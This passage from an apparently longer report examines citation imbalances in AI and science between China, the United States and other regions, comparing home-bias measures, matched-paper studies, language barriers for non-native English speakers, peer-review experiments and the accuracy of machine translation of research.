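In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a similar imbalance across 712,878 AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Chinese papers got half or less of their citations from abroad, while American papers got more than half. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the size of the home audience rather than the quality of the papers. China has published more AI papers a year than the United States since about 2015, so a Chinese author has more potential readers at home.

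Min and colleagues also compared the keywords of Chinese and American papers and found that China's lag in topics had disappeared by 2018. This makes differing interests a weaker explanation for the last years of the NeurIPS data. They may still explain part of it, because two countries can share the keyword "computer vision" while one works on tracking pedestrians and the other on medical scans.

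Min and colleagues found that papers with both Chinese and American authors attracted more citations than papers from either country alone, even when matched by year, venue and number of authors. A co-author abroad can introduce a paper to readers who would otherwise miss it. But teams that find partners abroad may also be better than average, and the matching can't rule that out.

Patents provide a separate test, since companies file most of the American ones and company laboratories were missing from the NeurIPS count. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found 876,668 American ones granted from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. They then measured how readily each country's patents cite the other's, allowing for the number available to cite. For Chinese patents in a given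 year, the measure is

p = (C_US ÷ N_US) ÷ (C_CN ÷ N_CN)

C_US and C_CN are the citations that Chinese patents made that year to American and Chinese patents. N_US and N_CN are the numbers of patents that the two countries had granted by then. If Chinese patents cited 200 of 2 million American patents and 400 of 1 million Chinese ones, their citation rate for American patents would be a quarter of their rate for Chinese ones, so p would be 0.25. A value of 1 would mean no preference for either country. The measure for American patents is the same, with the countries swapped.

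Fang and colleagues found that citation between China and the United States has risen in both directions since about 2005, with no sign that the two countries are separating. But they conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American patents than American inventors do on Chinese ones. This imbalance was greatest in algorithms and data-intensive fields, and smaller in hardware. The real imbalance is probably larger than the measured one, because the American total includes patents back to 1976, many of them too old to be worth citing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, found an imbalance in the same direction across the sciences as a whole.

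China grants patents in Chinese, so language could matter here, unlike at NeurIPS. However, American AI patents are less likely to cite Chinese patents than other American patents are, even though inventors in every field face the same language barrier. American AI inventors may have found less in China that they needed. Patent examiners also add many citations, so a citation doesn't always mean that the inventor knew of the earlier patent.

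### Africa, Latin America, Europe and the rest of Asia

Most regions publish too little AI research to appear in a comparison of the United States and China. Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, covered the whole world for one branch of AI, natural language processing, which deals with human language. They counted citations among about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's free online archive. They used a program to identify each paper's country from its first page, and it was exactly right for 84.5% of the 1,000 papers they checked by hand.

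Authors in North America and Western Europe wrote 65% of the papers. Those in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together wrote 3.7%, although people speak 710 languages in Indonesia, 524 in Nigeria and 228 in Brazil. Researchers can have a blind spot because the research was never done. If nobody in Lagos has the money to study how well a system handles a Nigerian language, researchers elsewhere have no paper on it to read or cite.

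Rungta and colleagues found that authors in the ten countries that published most cited their own country most, and that authors in all ten also cited the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada heavily. The five leading countries cited very little work from India, Spain, Italy or China. Neither the rivalry between the United States and China nor distrust of Chinese research can explain why others cite Spain and Italy so little.

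The average gap between the most and least cited of the ten countries grew from about 6 citations per paper in 2000 to 15 in 2021. Part of that growth occurred because a larger field produces more citations, which widens any difference. Over the same period, authors spread their references more evenly among countries. The gap between typical papers was also smaller than the average suggests. In 2021, the median American paper had 6 citations and the median Indian paper had 3. A small number of famous papers from the United States, Britain and Canada account for much of the rest of the average gap.

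The gaps remained when Rungta and colleagues compared papers from the same venue. The median American paper had more citations than the overall median at all 13 venues they examined, while the median Chinese or Indian paper did at none. The pattern was similar within topics. In relation extraction, which identifies how people or things in a text are connected, 100 American papers had a median of 10 citations, and 81 Chinese papers had a median of 6. These comparisons don't adjust for age, and many Chinese papers were recent, so they had had less time to collect citations. In a separate comparison of papers of equal age, the gap was about 3.5 citations after a year or two and 23 after fifteen years. Early neglect seems to last, perhaps because people find older papers through the reference lists of newer ones.

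All the papers in the archive are in English, so the inference from NeurIPS applies here too. Rungta and colleagues point out that active local communities publish in other languages, and the count excludes that work.

American papers don't have a citation advantage in every part of AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers on bias in AI and found a median of 13 citations for the 389 from the United States. The median was 21 for Canada, 19 for Austria, 17 for Spain and 14 for Britain. Only eleven countries had ten papers or more, so the study provides little evidence about the regions that publish least.

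*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, by Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, covers nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compares real links between countries with randomised ones that roughly preserve each country's number of citations and partners. China and the United States have exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008. Citations between them have kept growing, but more slowly than the randomised links predict.

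Judging by citations and joint papers together, Britain and Germany drew closer to the United States and away from China between 2000 and 2021. India, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. Within the European Union, the most productive countries drifted apart while strengthening their links with smaller neighbours, so researchers in Paris may be missing work from Munich as well as from Beijing. The study adds up citations in both directions, so it can't show which of two countries neglects the other's work.

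### Conferences since 2021

No one seems to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' count on a conference held in 2025 or 2026, when the balance of papers between countries was very different. China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). At ICLR in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total among the top 50 contributing institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

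China's total citations have risen with its output. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that China now also leads in highly cited AI papers. GovConExec's *China Leading in Global AI Research* reports an estimate by the research technology company Digital Science that China receives over 40% of the world's citation attention in AI. These figures don't show where the citations come from. If Chinese authors made half of all citations, and 65% of their citations but only 15% of everyone else's went to Chinese work, China would still receive 40% of the total.

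Newer studies look at which AI models researchers use. This is in some ways a better sign of attention than a citation, since someone who runs a model knows that it exists. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes WIRED magazine's analysis of more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers. About 3% had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. Meta's Llama models played a key part in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers by American authors.

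Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used large language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among articles from 2026 that used a single family of models, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China, after adjustment for factors such as field. Dunivin lists cost, access and language coverage among the possible reasons, so the difference doesn't show that researchers elsewhere are unaware of the Chinese models.

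Articles that compared several model families suggest that researchers outside China are well aware of Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, 62.1% of these articles included the Chinese model family Qwen, almost as many as included OpenAI's GPT models. Unless most of these articles came from Chinese institutions, many researchers elsewhere now treat Qwen as a standard point of comparison. They can do that without reading much Chinese research, because they only need to download Qwen to test it.

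## Citation counts: how much of the gap is bias and how much is size

Chinese AI papers get at least half of their citations from China, but Min and colleagues suspected this may reflect the size of the home audience. Even if authors ignored where papers came from, a country that publishes so much would supply a large share of the citations to every country's papers, including its own.

Even without any bias, a country that publishes more papers will get a larger share of its citations from home. Suppose one country publishes 30% of the world's papers and another publishes 3%, and all authors choose their references at random. The large country's papers then get 30% of their citations from home, and the small country's papers get 3%. The large country appears ten times as inward-looking, although no author preferred papers from home. To measure home bias, the tendency to cite work from one's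 own country more than its size would predict, researchers have to compare real citations with those expected from random choice. Most of them have done this for science as a whole and not for AI.

Researchers measuring this bias also have to decide which citations to count. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, distinguish between the references that a country's authors give and the citations that its papers receive. The share of received citations that comes from home depends on foreign authors as well as domestic ones. If American researchers stopped citing Chinese papers, China's home share would rise even if Chinese authors changed none of their references. A high home share can mean that Chinese authors overlook foreign work, that foreigners overlook Chinese work, or both.

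The share of a country's references that go to its own papers is unaffected by how foreigners cite, but it still depends on how much the country publishes. *Measuring national self-referencing patterns of major science producers* (Khelfaoui, Larregue and colleagues, 2020) found that this share fell between 1980 and 2017 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not in China. China's output grew enormously in those years, which gave its researchers more domestic papers to cite.

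### Subtracting the expected share

The economists Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, correct for size by subtraction:

home bias = (home citations ÷ all citations the country receives) − (the country's papers ÷ the world's papers)

The first fraction is the share of citations to a country's work that come from that country. The second is the benchmark, the share expected if references were chosen at random. A country that writes 15% of the world's papers writes about 15% of the reference lists, so in the random case it would supply about 15% of the citations to any country's work, including its own.

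Qiu and colleagues applied the formula to 3.75 million articles from 2000 to 2021 in 461 English-language journals, all in the top tenth of their field on two measures of influence. They collected 202 million citations of those articles from the Web of Science, a large index that also covers less influential journals. They divided each article with authors in several countries among those countries according to the addresses listed.

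China received 57.2% of its citations from home, against a benchmark share of 14.9%, so its home bias was 42.3 percentage points. India and Iran came next with 23.2 points each, and the United States had 15.9. Every country examined had some home bias. China's was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, and it grew steadily afterwards. China had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science; Iran had the largest in space science and Brazil in pharmacology. However, the cited articles all come from journals, while many of the best-known AI papers appear at conferences.

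Qiu and colleagues applied a similar formula to trade to check whether Chinese researchers cite each other for the same reasons that people buy local goods. They found that China's home bias in goods and services was among the lowest, so they suspect that its citation bias comes from its research system, where an author may have reason to cite a colleague who could later review a grant proposal. They didn't test that explanation, but a check on chemistry papers found that home citations in strongly home-biased countries were less likely to concern the same topic as the article they cited.

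Governments can also produce home citations by rewarding them. Baccini and Petrovich found unusual trends in 12 countries, including Italy, Iran and Indonesia but not China, and attribute the trends to policies that encouraged researchers to collect citations. A citation that an author adds as a favour or to raise a score is weak evidence of what that author has read. The author may still know the latest work from other countries.

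### Effects on rankings

Home bias affects national citation rankings, which politicians follow closely. In the top-journal data, the United States ranked first with over 81 million citations and China second with 16.9 million. Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the number its size predicted. For China, this meant counting each home citation as roughly a quarter of one. After this adjustment, China fell to fourth, behind Britain and Germany, while the United States stayed first.

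This correction treats every home citation above the benchmark as suspect. If part of the excess exists because foreign researchers overlook Chinese papers, those papers have already missed out on foreign citations, and the correction removes home citations as well.

AI rankings have the opposite problem, because they usually count home citations in full. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts China ahead in AI publications and citations. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* finds that China's average citations per AI paper have exceeded the American average since about 2019, but warns that these averages also depend on the size and citing habits of each country's research community.

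### Dividing by the expected share

*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) reaches a much milder conclusion about China. A Japanese government institute had reported that 62% of the citations of China's most-cited papers came from China, compared with 24% for the United States. Such figures had raised doubts, but Deng and colleagues thought people had drawn conclusions from them without allowing for China's growth.

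Deng and colleagues built a network of over 44 million papers from 1980 to 2025, joined by more than 1.8 billion citations, and had a computer shuffle the links. For example, if a Chinese paper from 2020 cites a Chinese paper from 2015, and a German paper from 2020 cites an American one from 2015, the computer can swap the two references so that the Chinese paper cites the American one and the German paper cites the Chinese one. After many such swaps, every paper still has the same number of references and citations, and the publication years still match, but nationality no longer influences who cites whom. They repeated the shuffle ten times to get an expected home share for each country.

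Deng and colleagues then divided the actual home share by the expected one. A ratio of 1 means a country cites itself as often as chance would predict, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often. China's actual home share of citations received was above 50% and still rising, but its expected share had grown proportionally faster, so its ratio had been falling for about fifteen years. Its ratio for references given fell too, and both ratios stayed above 1. China's ratio for citations received was low compared with those of the United States, India, Britain and Germany. Deng and colleagues conclude that China's home bias is shrinking and is no stronger than that of other large producers.

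Their shuffle also has weaknesses. They assigned each paper only to its first author's country, which hides international teams. They also didn't hold the field constant, so the shuffle could redirect a chemistry paper's reference to a psychology paper. This matters for countries that specialise. In 2021 China produced 45% of the top-journal articles in materials science but 26% across all fields, according to Qiu and colleagues. A Chinese materials scientist who cited the field's papers in exact proportion to each country's output would therefore look biased in a network that covers all of science.

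### The same figures measured both ways

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice between subtracting and dividing. Neither paper makes the comparison below. It uses the home shares and home biases that Qiu and colleagues published to work out the benchmark shares, then calculates the ratios from them.

| Country | Home share of citations | Benchmark share | Difference (points) | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
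|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.75 | 4.7 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 28 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 15 | about 60 |

China has by far the largest home bias when measured by subtraction. By division, India's is about twice China's, and Iran's is about four times China's.

The last column helps to explain the reversal. No country can get more than 100% of its citations from home, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the expected share. Baccini and Petrovich point out that a country with a third of the world's papers can't have a ratio above about 3, while one with 3.3% could reach 30. Even if every citation of a Chinese paper came from China, China's ratio in this table would be 6.7, below India's actual figure.

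The ratio also tends to fall as a country grows. Suppose a country's authors take half of their references from home out of habit and choose the other half at random from the world's papers. When the country publishes 5% of the world's papers, its home share is 52.5% (50% from habit and 2.5% from random choice), so its ratio is 10.5. When it publishes 25%, its home share is 62.5% and its ratio is 2.5. The ratio has dropped by about three quarters, although the authors' habits haven't changed. A falling ratio in a country that has grown as fast as China is therefore weak evidence that its researchers have become more open to foreign work.

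Size affects subtraction too, but less. In the same example, the difference falls from 47.5 points to 37.5. Qiu and colleagues found that China's difference rose, which growth alone wouldn't cause if they had set the benchmark correctly.

There is some reason to doubt the benchmark. The arithmetic above explains how India can overtake China, but not why Deng and colleagues rank China low even beside the United States. In the table, China's ratio is more than twice the American one. The most likely reason is that the benchmark share of 14.9% covers the whole period from 2000 to 2021, while China published most of its top-journal articles late in that period and the papers citing them came later still. By then researchers in China were writing a far larger share of the world's reference lists. On a London School of Economics blog, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay put China's share of world publications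 at 5% in 2000 and 26% in 2018.

With 26% as the benchmark, China's home bias would be 31 points instead of 42, and its ratio would be 2.2 instead of 3.8. The American figures would rise, because the American share of world science shrank as China's grew. This correction is rough because citations come from many different years, but it brings the two countries much closer together. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the publication years fixed when they shuffle.

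Timing doesn't explain everything. Qiu and colleagues also ran a regression, a method for separating several influences, using a benchmark calculated for each field in each of four periods. China's home bias was still about 30 points. That average gives every field and period equal weight, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42.3, but it is many times the figure for a typical country. The evidence supports a home bias in China that is substantial but smaller than 42 points. Whether it is growing or shrinking depends on the measure.

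### Distance and language

Qiu and colleagues also used the regression to test whether China's home bias is due to its location or its language. They added the distance between capitals and a measure of how closely related two countries' languages are. In the version with the strictest controls, adding both reduced a typical country's home bias from 3.4 points to 2.3, but the amount by which China exceeded the typical country stayed at 29.4 points. Countries with related languages did cite each other slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance.

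Language may still matter despite this result. Qiu and colleagues studied only articles from English-language journals, so anyone who could read one could read the others. They expect that including journals in other languages would increase the home bias of countries like China. How closely two languages are related is also a poor guide to who can read what. Swedish is much closer to English than Finnish is, but researchers in Helsinki read English papers too. The regression does suggest that something other than language explains the gap in citations of English papers.

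Distance has very little effect on citations. Wu and colleagues examined 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022, excluding self-citations, with a model that accounted for each city's output, its general tendency to attract citations, and the distance between cities. In their largest estimate, doubling the distance between cities in different countries would reduce citations by 1% to 2%. The same doubling would reduce joint papers in 2022 by more than a quarter. Distance makes it much harder to run a project together, but no harder to download a paper.

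After these adjustments, Wu and colleagues still found that researchers in both China and the United States strongly preferred to cite work from their own country, and that American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones. Other countries also cited China less than the model predicted, although the shortfall had shrunk over time.

For AI itself, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* already adjusts for size by comparing actual citations with randomised links. Two other ways of randomising confirmed that China and the United States exchange fewer citations than expected. The comparison includes only citations between different countries, so the shortfall isn't simply home bias. Chinese and American AI researchers seem to cite each other less than their citations of foreign work in general would predict.

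### Comparing similar papers

None of these measures rules out the possibility that Chinese papers get fewer foreign citations because they are worse. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, addressed this by comparing Chinese chemistry papers with similar papers from other countries. China is very strong in chemistry, so neglect there would be hard to explain by a lack of good work. Chemistry is also practical to study because PubMed, a free research database, covers most chemistry journals and can list papers on closely related topics.

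Qiu and colleagues started with the heads of chemistry laboratories who had published most in 31 leading journals. Excluding those in the United States left 751, of whom 156 worked in China. They matched these chemists' papers by journal, year, number of authors and the year the laboratory head finished a doctorate. They also matched them by citations from outside the United States, after reducing home citations to correct for home bias. This left 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 from other countries.

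For each paper, they used PubMed to find later papers on related topics that might reasonably have cited it and whose authors all worked in the United States. The American paper cited the earlier one in 3.2% of the 188,753 pairs. When the earlier paper was Chinese, the probability of a citation was 0.9 percentage points lower, a gap equal to 28% of the average rate.

The simpler comparisons Qiu and colleagues made before matching papers show how much a careless count can exaggerate the gap. Across all chemistry papers, Chinese ones received 48% fewer American citations than papers from other foreign countries. The gap was 34% among papers of the same age, and 24% among papers of the same age in the same journal. Allowing for Chinese papers being newer and appearing in different journals therefore halved the gap. The NeurIPS citation study made no such adjustment.

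The remaining discount showed no clear trend over the years, and Qiu and colleagues found no significant discount for any of the other leading chemistry countries they tested. American researchers cited Swiss and German papers more than comparable papers from elsewhere. American patents also cited Chinese papers about a third less than similar foreign papers, so the problem isn't confined to universities.

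The matched papers may not have been equally good. Qiu and colleagues judged quality partly by citations from the rest of the world. If researchers in Germany or Japan also overlook Chinese papers, those papers were better than their citations suggested, and the true American discount would be larger than 28%. But the discount would be smaller if the Chinese papers were less useful in ways that journals and citation counts don't reflect.

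### Attention and personal networks

Of the four causes of blind spots, secrecy and access can't explain the discount, because the papers appeared in leading journals that American universities generally subscribe to. Language is unlikely to explain it either, because the papers were in English and authors in English-speaking countries had no advantage over others. The remaining cause is attention, as it was at NeurIPS. American chemists either didn't notice the papers or didn't trust them.

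Several results suggest that failure to notice papers is a bigger problem than prejudice. The sample included 40 laboratory heads with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China, mostly in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. American researchers cited their papers at least as often as comparable papers from other countries, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were prejudiced against Chinese names. The discount was less than half as large for chemists in mainland China who had trained in the United States as for those who hadn't. There was no statistically significant discount when the American paper had an author with a Chinese name.

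Qiu and colleagues think personal networks are the best explanation. A chemist who spent three years at an American university knows people there, and they are likely to hear about her later papers from her or from each other. A researcher in California who grew up in China may have former classmates in Nanjing whose papers he follows. American chemists without such contacts can easily miss a paper that never comes up in conversation.

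The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. The result for training in the United States was significant only at the 10% level, so chance would produce an effect of that size fairly often. Chinese students who go to America are also among the best in their field, so their later papers may be better in ways that the matching missed. The estimated discount for American authors with Chinese names was about half of the overall one, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They may have a smaller discount, but this result doesn't show that they have none.

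Some results don't fit well with the explanation that contacts help papers get noticed. Qiu and colleagues found no significant benefit to Chinese papers from having an American co-author, although Min and colleagues did find that such joint papers in AI received more citations. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who moved to another country. After moving, these researchers wrote many more papers with people there, but the geography of their citations changed only slightly. Fry and MacGarvie, whose work on Covid-19 preprints Qiu and colleagues discuss, found that Chinese preprints received less attention than American ones but saw no sign that networks were the reason. Qiu and colleagues reply that networks may have mattered less for research on a disease that began in China, since everyone was already paying attention to work from there.

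Distrust could also explain the discount. Qiu and colleagues checked whether the discount was larger in areas of chemistry where journals had retracted papers, and found little difference. But American researchers might distrust Chinese universities in general, or dislike citing them for political reasons. The comparison with chemists with Chinese names in Singapore and Taiwan can't rule this out, because those chemists didn't work at Chinese universities. Foreign scientists working in mainland China would be a better test, but the sample included none.

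If networks are the main cause, more open publishing or translation would do little for work that is already in English. Visits, doctoral places and time in each other's laboratories would probably help more. Political tension that keeps students and researchers at home would make the problem worse, even if every paper stayed free to read.

Qiu and colleagues advise against applying their results to fields that work differently from chemistry, as AI does. AI researchers post preprints, share code and models, and compare systems on public benchmarks, where a good result can attract attention even from people who don't know the researchers. That should make networks less important for the most successful papers. But the field also produces so many papers that researchers have to choose what to read, and recommendations from people they know are one of the easiest ways to do that.

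The discount in chemistry also gives a rough idea of how much of China's home bias foreigners might cause. Of every 1,000 citations of Chinese papers in the top-journal data, 572 came from China and 428 from abroad. If all foreigners cited Chinese papers 28% too little, fair treatment would raise the 428 to about 594. China's home share would fall from 57% to 49%, and its home bias from 42 points to 34, so foreign neglect would explain only about a fifth of the bias. This assumes that researchers in every country and field behave like American chemists, which is surely too simple. Using China's 2018 share of world publications as the benchmark would lower the home bias further, to about 23 points. Some of what remains may be favours between colleagues, and some is probably good scholarship, because in the fields that China leads, much of the work most worth citing is Chinese.

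## Surveys and experiments on language and reputation

Chinese AI researchers publish in English and cite American work almost as readily as Americans do, but their reference lists can understate the language barrier. The lists don't show how long the researchers took to read the cited papers, or which conference talks they were too nervous to give. Surveys can measure some of these difficulties, and experiments can test whether reputation matters apart from language.

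### The cost of working in English

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists from eight countries who had each published at least one first-author paper in English. English is an official language in Britain and Nigeria. The researchers classed English proficiency as moderate in Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine, and as low in Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal. The scientists reported how long they had spent on the last paper they read, the last paper they wrote and the last talk they prepared in English.

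| | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries | Native English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | – |
| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | – |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 94% | 38% | – |
| Had a paper rejected because of its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Often or always had to improve the English when revising | 43% | 43% | 3% |

The figures for reading, writing and rejection are for scientists with only one paper in English. Someone who needs 91% more time per paper can read only about half as many in the same time. Amano and colleagues estimate that reading in English could take a doctoral student up to 19 extra working days a year. Among experienced scientists, the gap in writing time disappeared, but those from the low-proficiency countries still read more slowly. Some of the apparent improvement may be because people who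 struggled with English left research before the survey.

Surprisingly, scientists from the countries with the weakest English lost less time on writing and talks than those from countries with middling English. Amano and colleagues suspect this is because only people who can afford an education in English become researchers in poorer countries.

Language also kept people away from conferences. About half of the early-career Japanese and Spanish scientists often or always avoided giving talks in English, and about 30% often or always decided not to attend English-language conferences. As a result, native English speakers also miss work that these scientists might have presented.

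These results depend on people's own estimates, and scientists who find English difficult may have been more willing to respond. Non-native speakers also estimated how long the same tasks would take in their first language, and gave lower figures than native speakers reported for English. Amano and colleagues take this as evidence that the need to use English causes the delay. They are probably right, but people can easily underestimate how long an imaginary task would take. The survey took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and included no Chinese scientists. Environmental science is also not a close match for AI, and the researchers warn that the size of the disadvantage may differ between fields.

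### Language at computer science conferences

There is less direct evidence from computing. In *Motivations and Barriers to Communicating Software Engineering Research* (2026), 9 of 18 early-career researchers described language as a barrier, and one said that limited English made it harder to clarify ideas and join discussions. *LINC* (2025) surveyed 64 researchers in the United States who spoke English as a second language. They described the strain of following a complex discussion, taking notes and contributing in English during the same meeting. Both studies support Amano's general finding, but neither shows how much time AI researchers lose to language barriers.

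Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, examined 76,453 peer reviews of 20,827 submissions to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. They trained a program to pick out the sentences in which reviewers criticised or praised the clarity of the writing. They found a significant bias against authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken, although reviewers officially didn't know who the authors were. Lepp and Smith allowed for reviewers' other judgements of each paper, but some of the criticised papers may really have been harder to read.

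The bias changed only slightly after ChatGPT let authors correct their grammar for free, which suggests that grammar was not the whole reason for the criticism. Authors did use the tool. According to an estimate that Lepp and Smith cite, ChatGPT had substantially altered about 17.5% of the sentences in computer science preprints posted in January 2024. Its use was growing faster among first authors in China and continental Europe than among those in the United States and Britain.

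Interviews with 14 reviewers, authors and organisers suggested why. Reviewers had begun to recognise ChatGPT's style and to treat it as a clue to where authors came from. Authors knew this, and some described removing features that might give them away. The reviews end with the 2024 conference, and newer models may leave fewer such clues.

Experiments can separate wording from content by giving reviewers the same work in different English. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cites one such experiment, by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, as evidence that presentation can affect human reviewers. It also cites a simulated review from 2024 that found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish. Using AI reviewers instead might not reduce the influence of style. The paper also discusses work by Kousha and Thelwall, who found that in many fields ChatGPT's evaluations of research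 were more strongly associated with complex language and length than experts' were.

The language a paper studies can matter as well as the language its authors speak. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, looked for this effect in 15,645 reviews from natural language processing conferences. Experts labelled 529 comments by hand, and the researchers then searched the full set with the AI model that agreed best with the experts. One reviewer of a paper about Korean, for example, wanted its authors to test Japanese too, although they had never claimed that their method worked for other languages.

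Reviewers made biased comments on papers about languages other than English at a substantially higher rate than on papers about English alone. Some comments were favourable, such as praise for choosing a neglected language that paid little attention to the methods, but unfavourable ones were more common. Barkhordar and colleagues didn't measure how many papers went unpublished as a result, but a researcher who expects a reviewer to call work on Yoruba too narrow has a reason to study English instead.

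### What happens when reviewers see names

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how reputation affects peer review at a conference on web search and data mining, a field close to AI. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Two reviewers from each group scored each of the 500 papers. The researchers used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names as their measure of a paper's quality.

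Reviewers who saw names were more likely to recommend papers from prestigious sources. The odds of a positive score were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for one from a top-50 university and 2.10 times as high for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a reviewer who can't see names has a 25% chance of recommending a paper, odds 2.10 times as high would raise that chance to 41%, and odds 1.58 times as high would raise it to 34%.

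Nationality had no clear effect. Seeing the names multiplied the odds for American papers by 1.01, and for papers from the reviewer's own country by 1.15, which could easily have been chance. But the plausible range for American papers was about 0.66 to 1.55, so the experiment could have missed a moderate bias in either direction. It also compared American papers with those from all other countries together, so it might not have detected a bias against China alone. All four companies were American, so a preference for famous employers would have helped many American authors even if reviewers ignored nationality.

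In an earlier experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Foreign authors did better when reviewers could see their names, which also suggests that a foreign name doesn't always count against a paper.

The main AI conferences now hide names during review, as ICLR has done since 2018, so the effect on scores matters less there. Bidding, the stage before review, is more relevant to blind spots. Reviewers at the web search conference looked through titles and abstracts and bid on the papers they were willing to review. Those who saw names bid on an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. A researcher scanning a list of new preprints makes a similar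 choice with all the names visible, but can ignore the whole list, whereas reviewers have to bid on something.

Matthew Harris and colleagues tested country labels more directly in 2017. *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, a report from the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado, describes how they recruited 347 clinicians in England for what was presented as a speed-reading survey. The clinicians read four research abstracts, each labelled with one of four universities. Two of the universities, Harvard and Freiburg, were in rich countries, and the other two, including Addis Ababa in Ethiopia, were in poor ones. Harris and colleagues then switched the labels and compared how each clinician rated the same abstract when it was attributed to a rich country and to a poor one.

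According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the clinicians showed little bias about the strength of the evidence. But they rated research as more relevant when it seemed to come from a rich country, in three of the four abstracts and overall, and were more likely to recommend it to colleagues. This may hinder the spread of knowledge more than bias about the strength of evidence would, because a doctor who thinks an Ethiopian study is sound but doesn't mention it to anyone does nothing to help others find it.

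Harris's method isolates the label better than the conference experiment, because nothing else about the abstract changed. But the label combined a country with a university's reputation, and Harvard has an unusually strong one. The result may also apply poorly to AI. An English doctor can reasonably wonder whether a treatment tested in Ethiopian hospitals would suit patients in Leeds, whereas a method for training neural networks should work the same way in both places. China is also not a poor country, and it is well known in AI. A closer test, which neither experiment ran, would give AI researchers the same abstract under the names of Stanford and Tsinghua and ask which version they would read in full.

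### Machine translation of research

Machine translation can now convey most of what a scientific paper reports. In *Science Across Languages*, Kleidermacher and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to translate six articles from English into 28 languages. The model wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about each original, then answered them using only the translation. It got 95.9% right on average, compared with 97.3% when it read the English version. The lowest average was 91.7%, for Tamil. Google Translate's translations scored 95.8%, so a specialised method wasn't necessary.

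Because the same model translated the articles, set the questions and answered them, it could have made the same mistake with a term each time and still scored well. Kleidermacher and Zou therefore also asked 15 researchers to read translations of their own papers in their native languages. Fourteen found few or no problems with the information, but 13 complained about unnatural language or technical terms. The model had translated "switching", as in magnetic switching, with a Chinese word that fitted less well than another. A third of the researchers thought the model had translated too many terms that they knew better in English.

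All these articles were translated from English, the direction least relevant to what English speakers miss. People who read a translation into English often can't check it against the original. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a test in which experts assessed three commercial models' translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. The models sometimes invented fluent text where a term was difficult or the source was damaged. The paper advises non-experts to check specialised vocabulary against other scholarship and not to rely on a single translation as evidence.

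Ancient Greek medicine is an extreme case, since models are trained on much more text in modern Chinese. But a term that Chinese researchers have only just coined will also be rare in the training data, and an English reader can't tell from a fluent translation that the model guessed its meaning. This is a serious problem for someone trying to reproduce an experiment, though it hardly matters to someone checking what a paper is about.

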